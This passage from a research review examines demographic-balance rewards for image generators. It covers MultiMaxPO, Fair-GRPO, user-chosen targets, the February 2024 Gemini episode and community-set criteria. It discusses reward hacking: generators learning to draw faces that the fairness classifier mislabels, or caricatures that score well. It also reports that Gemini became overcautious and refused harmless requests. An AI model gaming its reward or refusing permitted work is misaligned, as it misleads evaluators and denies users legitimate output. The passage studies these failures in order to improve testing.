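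Two other checks also suggest that MultiMaxPO's gains are mostly real. Agreement between pairs of evaluators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.37–0.45 for the original model to 0.49–0.56 after tuning. Images that only CLIP misclassified would have lowered it. On the images where all three evaluators gave the same label, the Fairness Score rose from 0.284 to 0.695. However, this subset underrepresents people FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, because all three evaluators agreed on only 14% to 26% of them.

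Removing the KL penalty raised the score by about 0.02 under every evaluator, so the penalty was not what prevented exploitation of the classifier in these runs. Longer training might give a different result. Onoda and colleagues report only one checkpoint, after 360 steps, and leave human evaluation to future work.

### Fair-GRPO's check for reward hacking

Chen and colleagues checked for reward hacking by plotting Fair-GRPO's training reward alongside their bias index at successive checkpoints. Both rose steadily, and the index reached about 0.67. They conclude that training avoided reward hacking and "genuinely guided the model to optimize the fairness".

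The plot can't support that conclusion, because the reward and the index both use labels from the same classifier, SpaFreq. If the generator had learned to draw faces that SpaFreq mislabels, both lines would still have risen. The paper's appendix adds the index's components for each attribute and loaded word, and curves of the training loss and KL divergence. The curves show that training was stable, but the appendix contains no labels from people or another classifier for the tuned images.

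The plot does show that the gain carried over to new prompts, since Chen and colleagues kept the evaluation prompts separate from the training prompts. SpaFreq was also accurate at the start, classifying gender correctly in 97.9% of 518 hand-labelled images, age in 95.4% and race in 92.3%. But those images came from eight other generators before any balance tuning, and the U-Net result shows why accuracy on ordinary images may not last once a generator trains against the classifier.

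Chen and colleagues could have done a better check with little extra work by running the FairFace classifier on the tuned model's output. They had already run it on the same 518 images, where it scored above 90% on all three attributes. Onoda and colleagues' version of the count-based reward offers some reassurance. It raised the racial Fairness Score under all three of their evaluators, though by much less than MultiMaxPO did, so this type of reward is unlikely to work only by exploiting its classifier's errors.

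### Balance on the wrong prompts

A generator can be balanced by default but skewed when a prompt describes a person's character or status. Chen and colleagues measured eight generators on neutral prompts and on prompts with nine loaded words. SDXL had the best default diversity, 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.29 on the measure for loaded words, which is close to a worst case and below the average of 0.43. Its scores for individual words, calculated from the published components, included 0.26 for "successful", 0.29 for "aggressive" and 0.45 for "professional".

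SDXL's gender entropy was 0.997 on neutral prompts, equivalent to a 53/47 split, but 0.24 for "a poor person", equivalent to 96/4. FLUX.1-dev was less diverse on neutral prompts (0.69), but its entropy barely changed with loaded words (0.67). Ranking the two models on neutral prompts alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for many purposes.

Tuning can widen this difference. After Fair-GRPO tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was almost perfectly balanced by gender on neutral prompts, where entropy rose from 0.987 to 0.9999. For "professional", entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, as the split went from 73/27 to 79/21. A developer who monitored only the neutral prompts would have seen only the improvement.

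On FLUX.1-dev, MultiMaxPO improved gender balance on the neutral training prompts but not on occupation prompts, where the original skew was in the opposite direction. Onoda and colleagues report that, in one run, the share of 16-image batches with both genders rose from 48% to 62% on the training prompts. On occupation prompts the share stayed at 52%, and the FairFace score hardly changed (0.705 to 0.701). CLIP and FairFace agreed on the gender of about 98% of the people, so the reward measured gender correctly. Training raised the reward, but on prompts that did not represent the test prompts.

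### Pooled balance and the batch one user sees

The Fairness Score pools images from all prompts, but a person who asks for pictures of an ecologist sees only pictures of ecologists. Entropy separates the two. For the group shown, G, and the prompt, C,

H(G) = H(G | C) + I(G; C)

The left side is the pooled variety. H(G | C) is the average variety within a prompt, and I(G; C), the mutual information, is how much the prompt reveals about the group. Suppose a generator shows engineers and nurses equally often, and each occupation is 90% White and 10% Black. The pooled entropy is 0.47 bits, all of it within prompts. If tuning leaves the engineers unchanged but makes 90% of the nurses Black, the pooled shares become equal and the entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy within each occupation is still 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from a new association between race and occupation.

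Onoda and colleagues therefore also counted the groups in each 16-image batch, using FairFace's labels.

| Method | Pooled Fairness Score | Average groups per batch | Batches with all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.494 | 3.32 | 9.0% |
| GRPO, k = 1 | 0.521 | 3.52 | 15.5% |
| GRPO, count-based | 0.561 | 3.58 | 16.7% |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 3.70 | 19.2% |
| Equal shares for every prompt | 1 | 4.86 | 86% |

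MultiMaxPO's large lead in pooled balance nearly disappears here. It added only about one more group for every eight batches than the count-based reward did. Even GRPO with k = 1, which hardly changed the pooled score, achieved much of the gain in coverage. MultiMaxPO's small advantage is surprising because it rewards sets for covering every group. One possible reason is that the training prompts described only "a person", so training did little to break the links between particular jobs and groups.

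Sample batches can look better than the average batch. Onoda and colleagues give counts for three occupations, and all three tuned batches contain all five groups, but fewer than one in five tuned batches overall do. For "structural engineer", the original batch had 11 White people, no Black people and 5 others, while the tuned batch had 1 White person, 1 Black person and 14 others, including 7 labelled Latino.

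### Skews in attributes outside the reward

Balancing one attribute can widen the gap in another that the reward omits. When Shen and colleagues balanced race alone, the racial gap fell from 0.42 to 0.12, but the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Balancing gender alone raised the racial gap slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

Separate totals for race, gender and age can also hide a missing combination. If the three were independent, the share of young Black women would be the product of the shares of young people, women and Black people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) calculates this product as 5.27% for its images, but four of its eight generators produced no young Black women, and the other four averaged 1.3%. Misclassification could explain this only if errors in age, gender and race affected the same people.

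Five races and two genders give ten combinations. MultiMaxPO raised the share of batches containing the rarest combination from 13.5% to 23.8%. If all ten were equally common, each would appear in about 81% of batches.

### Faces that are easy to classify

A generator could also obtain a balance reward by producing caricatures that the classifier labels correctly. MultiMaxPO rewards the highest score for each group, and CLIP gives higher scores to faces that more closely match a group's description. Onoda and colleagues define each group for CLIP with several phrases, including "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person" and "a photo of a light-skinned European person". An image of a light-skinned Black person may therefore receive a lower reward than an image of a dark-skinned Black person. Fair-GRPO creates less incentive to caricature because it gives no extra reward once the classifier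 has assigned the label.

There is little direct evidence on whether tuning has this effect. No study of balance rewards had people compare faces of the same group before and after tuning and say which looked more stereotyped. The closest finding is Shen and colleagues' mislabelled faces, which show the opposite fault because their appearance doesn't match their label.

The indirect evidence is ambiguous, because the rise in agreement between MultiMaxPO's evaluators could mean that the faces became more typical and so easier to label. A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the faces it labels. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,832 faces from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP identified race correctly 95% to 96% of the time, and three classifiers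 agreed almost perfectly. On photographs of real people, Onoda and colleagues measured 77% for their CLIP classifier and 80% for FairFace. The tests used different racial categories, which explains part of the difference, but naming a group probably also produces unusually clear examples of it.

Generators exaggerate gender even without a balance reward. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) manually sorted 15,000 images of hospital staff and other people, generated by six models, and found strongly marked sex characteristics and no androgynous figures. Auditors who examine only a tuned model could therefore blame the reward for exaggeration that existed before tuning.

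Stereotypes can also enter through the background. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, used the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and found that earlier debiasing methods changed the house along with the man's race. Those methods edit or steer the model without a reward, but a balance reward that scores only the person would not discourage the same change.

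Two measurements could detect narrower or more stereotyped depictions. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, convert faces into vectors and calculate

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

In all three generators tested, faces classified as Black were more alike than those of other groups. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign of stereotyping. A face-recognition network that is worse at telling darker-skinned people apart would produce the same result, so how the gap changes after tuning would be more informative than its size.

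People classified as Black had an average skin lightness of 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in those from Imagen 4 Fast, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Two models could therefore produce the same share of people classified as Black, even if those in one model's images mostly had lighter skin. Lighting affects this measurement, so it works best when prompts ask for plain, evenly lit portraits.

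### A sounder test

A convincing test would use several classifiers that differ from the reward in both architecture and training data. Researchers should not use these classifiers to choose the settings or the checkpoint, because picking whichever scores best also optimises the score. They should also report how many images each classifier leaves out. In Onoda and colleagues' study, FairFace's results exclude images without a detectable face, which made up 4.4% of the original model's images, 1.4% of MultiMaxPO's and 10.7% of those from GRPO with k = 1.

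People need to label a sample of the tuned images without knowing which model made them. In *EquiSteer* (2026), a test of a method for steering image generators, two annotators labelled 600 images without seeing the classifier's labels or knowing whether the method had been switched on. People do not agree perfectly either. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators, who could mark a person's gender as ambiguous, reached a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. Mucher and colleagues found a kappa of 0.79 between two people and 0.72 between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.46 for the Hispanic category, which the raters often confused with White. Gains that depend on images shifting between those two categories deserve particular caution.

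Human judgement matters even more for stereotypes than for counting. Dai and colleagues found that people's ratings of stereotyping correlated at 0.84 with those of vision-language models in cases about race, gender, profession and age, but only 0.51 to 0.60 in other cases. Ratings of individual pictures could still differ widely. For example, people gave 4.25 out of 5 to a picture of someone driving a golf cart at a resort, while one model gave it 0.

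The test prompts should include occupations, loaded words and phrasings not used in training, and results should be reported both for each prompt and pooled. Combinations of attributes need their own counts. Prompts that don't call for people show whether the tuning has changed images it shouldn't affect. Onoda and colleagues tried 80 of these and found a visible person in 1.6% of the tuned model's images, compared with 2.2% of the original's. Chen and colleagues checked Fair-GRPO on only five such prompts, by looking at the images.

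Measures of image quality need care because many of them have demographic preferences. Suppose a score averages 0.30 for pictures of White people and 0.28 for equally good pictures of Black people. Moving from a 90/10 split to an even one lowers the overall average from 0.298 to 0.290, although no picture has become worse. Comparing each group with itself avoids this:

change in quality = Σ_g s_g × (Q_g after − Q_g before)

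Here Q_g is the average score for group g, and the weights s_g are the same before and after tuning. The calculation also shows whether quality fell for one group while rising for another. People should still inspect the images, since Hong and colleagues found that HPS and similar scores barely penalise malformed limbs.

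## Who sets the target, and when balance is the wrong answer

Almost all the balance rewards and fairness measures described so far use equal shares as the target. Developers could instead match each group's share of a real population, let users choose the shares, or vary the target with the prompt. The choice matters more as tuning improves, because a better-tuned generator will follow even a badly chosen target more reliably.

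### Equal shares and real-world shares

A target of equal shares requires no demographic statistics, and it doesn't carry past discrimination into new images. If employers once kept women out of a profession, generated images of it don't have to keep underrepresenting women.

However, a generator that is balanced on one list of groups can be skewed on another. The FairFace classifier has seven racial categories, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Equal shares would give those three categories 43% of the images between them and White people 14%. With only four categories (White, Black, Latino and Asian), White people and Asian people would each get 25%.

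Matching real-world shares can correct a stereotype without requiring agreement that every job or role should look balanced. The Washington Post (2024) reports that SDXL showed only non-White people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of US food stamp recipients were White. Matching real-world shares would also mean generating far more female scientists than Gupta and Brown found in Stable Diffusion's images.

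But someone has to choose the population. Doctors in the United States, in the user's own country and worldwide have different demographics. The statistics may also reflect unfair treatment. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, refuse to use US arrest records or poverty rates as targets because these figures reflect systemic factors such as policing patterns. They accept employment statistics, although unequal schooling and hiring shape those too. They may be distinguishing by harm, since linking a group to crime in a picture insults its members more than showing them as doctors does. If so, the decision depends on a moral judgement about the prompt as well as on the quality of the data.

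The usual fairness measures can't be used to decide whether balance is the right target, because they already assume equal shares. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model estimates that doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A generator that matched those figures would get a Fairness Score of only 0.60 out of 1.

### Declaring a target and checking it

Nizam and Davis propose that users choose a target openly and measure how closely the images match it. Their system leaves the generator unchanged. A user picks a goal, such as equal shares or US statistics, and GPT-4o returns a list of groups with proportions, sources and a confidence estimate. The system writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among these prompts in the chosen proportions. If GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, the system falls back on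 equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a dermatology scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

They measure the remaining error as

alignment error = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

where p_i is the share of group i in the images and q_i is its target share. They tested the system on 30 occupations, with 50 images per occupation for each of three targets:

- Uniform gives each racial group on GPT-4o's list the same share.
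- Intermediate averages the uniform target with the estimated real-world shares. For the doctors above, it would ask for 40% White and 15% Black people.
- Extreme gives most of the images to one group, as a test of control, not as a goal.

With the original prompts, 69% of images for high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon showed Type II skin, and under 2% showed Type V or VI. The uniform target reduced Type II to 27% and raised Types V and VI to 30%. The average error across all jobs, relative to equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The intermediate target gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin for high-status jobs. None of the three settings used unmixed real-world shares, so the experiment shows that users can adjust the mix but doesn't test how well the system reproduces actual statistics.

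Asking for diversity in general terms is less reliable than specifying numbers. EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed phrases to prompts, produced dark skin in 93% of images for low-status jobs and had a higher average error than no correction. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator responds more strongly to requests for dark skin.

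User-chosen targets suit people with different needs, such as a publisher illustrating a textbook for one country. They also let users exclude groups, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge, because the same control that produces an even mix can assign every image to one group. The developer is still responsible, since many users will never open the settings and will get the developer's default.

### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

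Some prompts determine who should appear in the image. Baum and Villasenor argue in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people typical of each city. Historical prompts can be even more restrictive, as Google found soon after adding an image generator to its Gemini chatbot.

Users posted pictures that Gemini had made of America's Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men. Other pictures, according to AP, showed Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Critics, including Elon Musk, accused Google of bias against White people. On February 22, about three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

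Google gave its explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that a request for a specific kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response.

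It is unclear how common the errors were. AP could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures. Before the shutdown, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher and several other people, and got pictures of White people. Some of the criticised pictures were less clearly wrong than others. Critics objected to a Black Viking, for example, but the Post notes archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

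### What is known about the cause

Raghavan's word "tuned" could refer to training, hidden instructions or some other adjustment. The post mentions neither preference data nor a reward model, so the episode is not evidence about preference tuning.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributes the problem to software that rewrote users' prompts to add diversity, and notes that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts too. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, or generating extra images and giving priority to those of people with darker skin. The second method would resemble best-of-n selection with skin tone as the score. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

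Whatever caused that failure, a balance reward could cause it too. Fair-GRPO rewards equal shares of demographic groups on every training prompt. If those prompts included "a German soldier in 1943", it would reward the generator for showing a mix of races.

### Changes after the withdrawal

Google's cofounder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Fortune (2024). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new product guidelines, better launch processes and more evaluation in a note reviewed by NPR (2024).

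Images of people began to return in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, starting in English. The feature excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and depictions of minors. Google said it had improved its technology, evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that Google later extended access to free accounts.

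In the announcement, Google did not specify what mix of people it now considered right. Defaults also remained a problem. In the January 2026 tests for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated mostly images of white women in response to neutral prompts.

### Targets that depend on the prompt

A target can vary with the prompt and still depend on the wrong features of it. Baum and Villasenor found in early 2024 that DALL-E 3 tended to add the word "diverse" to the prompt when they asked for "a group of rich people" but not when they asked for "rich people". For "a successful person", they got 20 pictures of people who looked white, male and young. The rewritten prompts hadn't mentioned these traits, so the skew came from the image generator.

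Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether facts could set the target for historical scenes. They compiled 756 records of the races or genders of people who took part in historical events. A language model labelled the records using Wikipedia, and two annotators found about 93% of a sample correct. They then compared each record with FairFace's labels for the generated faces.

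Adding "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt reduced DALL-E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present from 64.9% to 56.6%. Images already showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the records listed, and the phrase raised this to 2.0. When Wan and colleagues also gave the generator relevant facts from Wikipedia, accuracy rose to 68.6% and the excess fell to 1.0. Some of the remaining excess may come from misclassification, because labelling a single White soldier as Latino adds a group to the count.

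*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) reports that most generators it tested still showed too little diversity rather than overcorrecting. Adobe Firefly showed more diversity but often ignored historical or cultural context. Methods that took context into account balanced the two better.

A weak method can look sensitive to context because it changes little. On prompts for historically male roles, *FairImagen* mostly continued to show men, while a method that cycles through prompts naming each group introduced women. The paper presents this as an advantage, but *FairImagen* also had a smaller effect on ordinary occupations. A better test would check that a method changes images of ordinary occupations a lot and images of historical roles very little.

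A prompt-dependent target also gives considerable power to whoever supplies the facts. If a language model chooses the target, its errors pass into the images, and it may treat disputed history as settled. An explicit request should still take precedence over the historical record, such as when someone asks for a Black Founding Father for a stage production.

### Criteria chosen by community groups

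In the methods so far, a developer, a statistician or a single user chooses the target. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, instead asked people in Montreal what pictures of good public spaces should show. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations, including disability groups, immigrant centres and LGBTQ+ organisations. Participants looked at pictures of existing spaces and proposed 634 concepts, which they and the researchers merged and ranked until six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

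Eighteen participants then compared pairs of SDXL images. For each pair, the website showed only three of the six criteria, because participants had found it tiring to judge all six at once. They moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The diversity criterion covered both the people in a space and its possible uses. A single picture of a plaza can show a varied crowd, so comparing two such pictures can capture this kind of diversity, unlike comparing two portraits.

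Mushkani and colleagues tuned SDXL with DPO on 35,510 of these comparisons. In about 2,200 new comparisons, participants preferred the tuned model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, so the tuned model won about 70% of the comparisons in which they had a preference. They were neutral in about 1,100 comparisons, or about half of the total.

Neutral ratings were especially common for inclusivity and diversity. Some participants said subtle or symbolic features were hard to see. Images from prompts written by a language model also received more neutral ratings than images from participants' prompts, perhaps because the language model's prompts were less specific. The tuned model drew clearer paths and seating but did not consistently add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. A neutral rating can therefore mean that two images are equally good or that both lack what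 the participant was looking for.

Participants also disagreed about what mattered. Some valued diversity more than comfort, while others could not separate comfort from safety. Participants with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. Some of them were more likely to favour the tuned model, but one participant with a disability favoured it by a smaller margin than others did. Two people who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference between the models. They may not have shared the others' understanding of the criteria, but two people are too few to establish this.

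The tuning method discarded much of this disagreement. DPO needs one winner per pair, so Mushkani and colleagues took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose a participant prefers a plaza with steps for comfort and invitingness, but prefers one with a ramp for accessibility. The plaza with steps wins by two votes to one, and training makes the model more likely to generate steps, even though steps exclude some people. Training also ignored neutral ratings. Separate rewards for each criterion, or a minimum standard for accessibility, would preserve more of what participants said, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the criteria.

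### Harm thresholds chosen by the user

Another response to disagreement is to give each person a different model. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) do this for harmful content in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They argue that a parent protecting a child and a researcher studying trauma need different limits.

The researchers invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, gender, religion and health. GPT-4.1-mini then inferred which of seven kinds of content each user would allow, including violence, sexuality, hate and harassment. For each harmful concept, the researchers made one harmful and one safe image. The safe image is marked as preferred if the user bans that kind of content, and the harmful image if the user allows it and the prompt calls for it. A small added module feeds a numerical summary of the user into the generator, and DPO trains the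 module on these pairs.

The researchers tested five profiles on SDXL. On their own harmful prompts, classifiers flagged 58% of images from the original model, 39% under the most permissive profile and 10% under the strictest. They flagged 47% with AlignGuard, which applies one standard to everyone. Even the most permissive profile was stricter than AlignGuard on this test, so the results provide little evidence that the method frees users from excessive filtering.

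Across the simulated users, 68% of images respected the user's limits, compared with 57% for the best alternative, which rewrote prompts for AlignGuard. GPT-4.1-mini did most of the judging, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but it had also generated the users' preferences. The test therefore measures how well the image generator follows those preferences, not whether real people would want the resulting limits.

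Inferring users' content limits from their demographics can be stereotyping. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let users set their limits explicitly. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that received only the lists of banned and allowed content respected the limits 51% of the time, compared with 64% for a version that also received the user's profile. The profile was bound to help, because GPT-4.1-mini had derived the limits from it.

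A deeper objection is that bias affects people other than the user. A user who agrees to see gore takes on most of the risk personally, but one who allows hateful images can't consent for the group those images demean or for anyone who sees them later. Lei and colleagues propose a universal minimum standard for material such as child sexual abuse images, but they treat hate and harassment as matters of personal preference. Hateful images can have legitimate uses, such as training content moderators, but a user's tolerance of hateful content doesn't indicate how they will use the image.

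Letting users set their own targets for who appears raises a similar problem. If 60% of users ask to see only White people and 40% only Black people, the images as a whole match the user population, but each user sees only one group. Lei and colleagues warn of "visual echo chambers", and Platformer predicts that chatbots with memory will show people more of what they already want to see.

### People outside the categories

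Whatever the target, a developer needs a list of groups to divide images among. FairFace sorts every face it detects into one of seven races and one of two genders. It has no category for non-binary, Indigenous or mixed-race people, so it gives them the nearest label. A generator can therefore score perfectly without ever showing anyone from these groups, and tuning can remove them from its images without changing the score.

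Some rewards could discourage ambiguous appearances. MultiMaxPO credits an image only if it raises the set's best score for some group. An androgynous face that scores 0.5 for each gender earns nothing once the set contains a clearly masculine face and a clearly feminine one. Adding a third category would not easily fix this, because being non-binary is an identity with no single look that a classifier could detect.

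Racial labels pose a related difficulty because, as Nizam and Davis point out, racial categories are social, vary between places and can't be reliably read from a face. They use racial labels in prompts because employment statistics use them, but they evaluate the images by skin tone, which is visible. Skin tone is also limited, since people from very different backgrounds can have the same tone.

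A mismatch between racial labels and skin tone can also reveal stereotyping within a group. In one extreme test, Nizam and Davis asked for 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people. Of the 50 images, 43 fell in the darkest skin type and none in the two next-darkest types. The generator apparently drew Black people with almost no variation in skin tone, which a count of racial labels would not have shown.

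*KG-FairDiff* (2026) criticises fixed demographic templates for ignoring cultural context, and instead rewrites prompts using about 1,200 facts about culture and bias. Longer lists of groups and facts can include more people, but they make balance harder to measure. Two genders, seven races and three age groups already make 42 combinations, more than twice the number of images in a 16-image training batch. Adding traits such as disability and religion would multiply that number, and many such traits don't show in a portrait.
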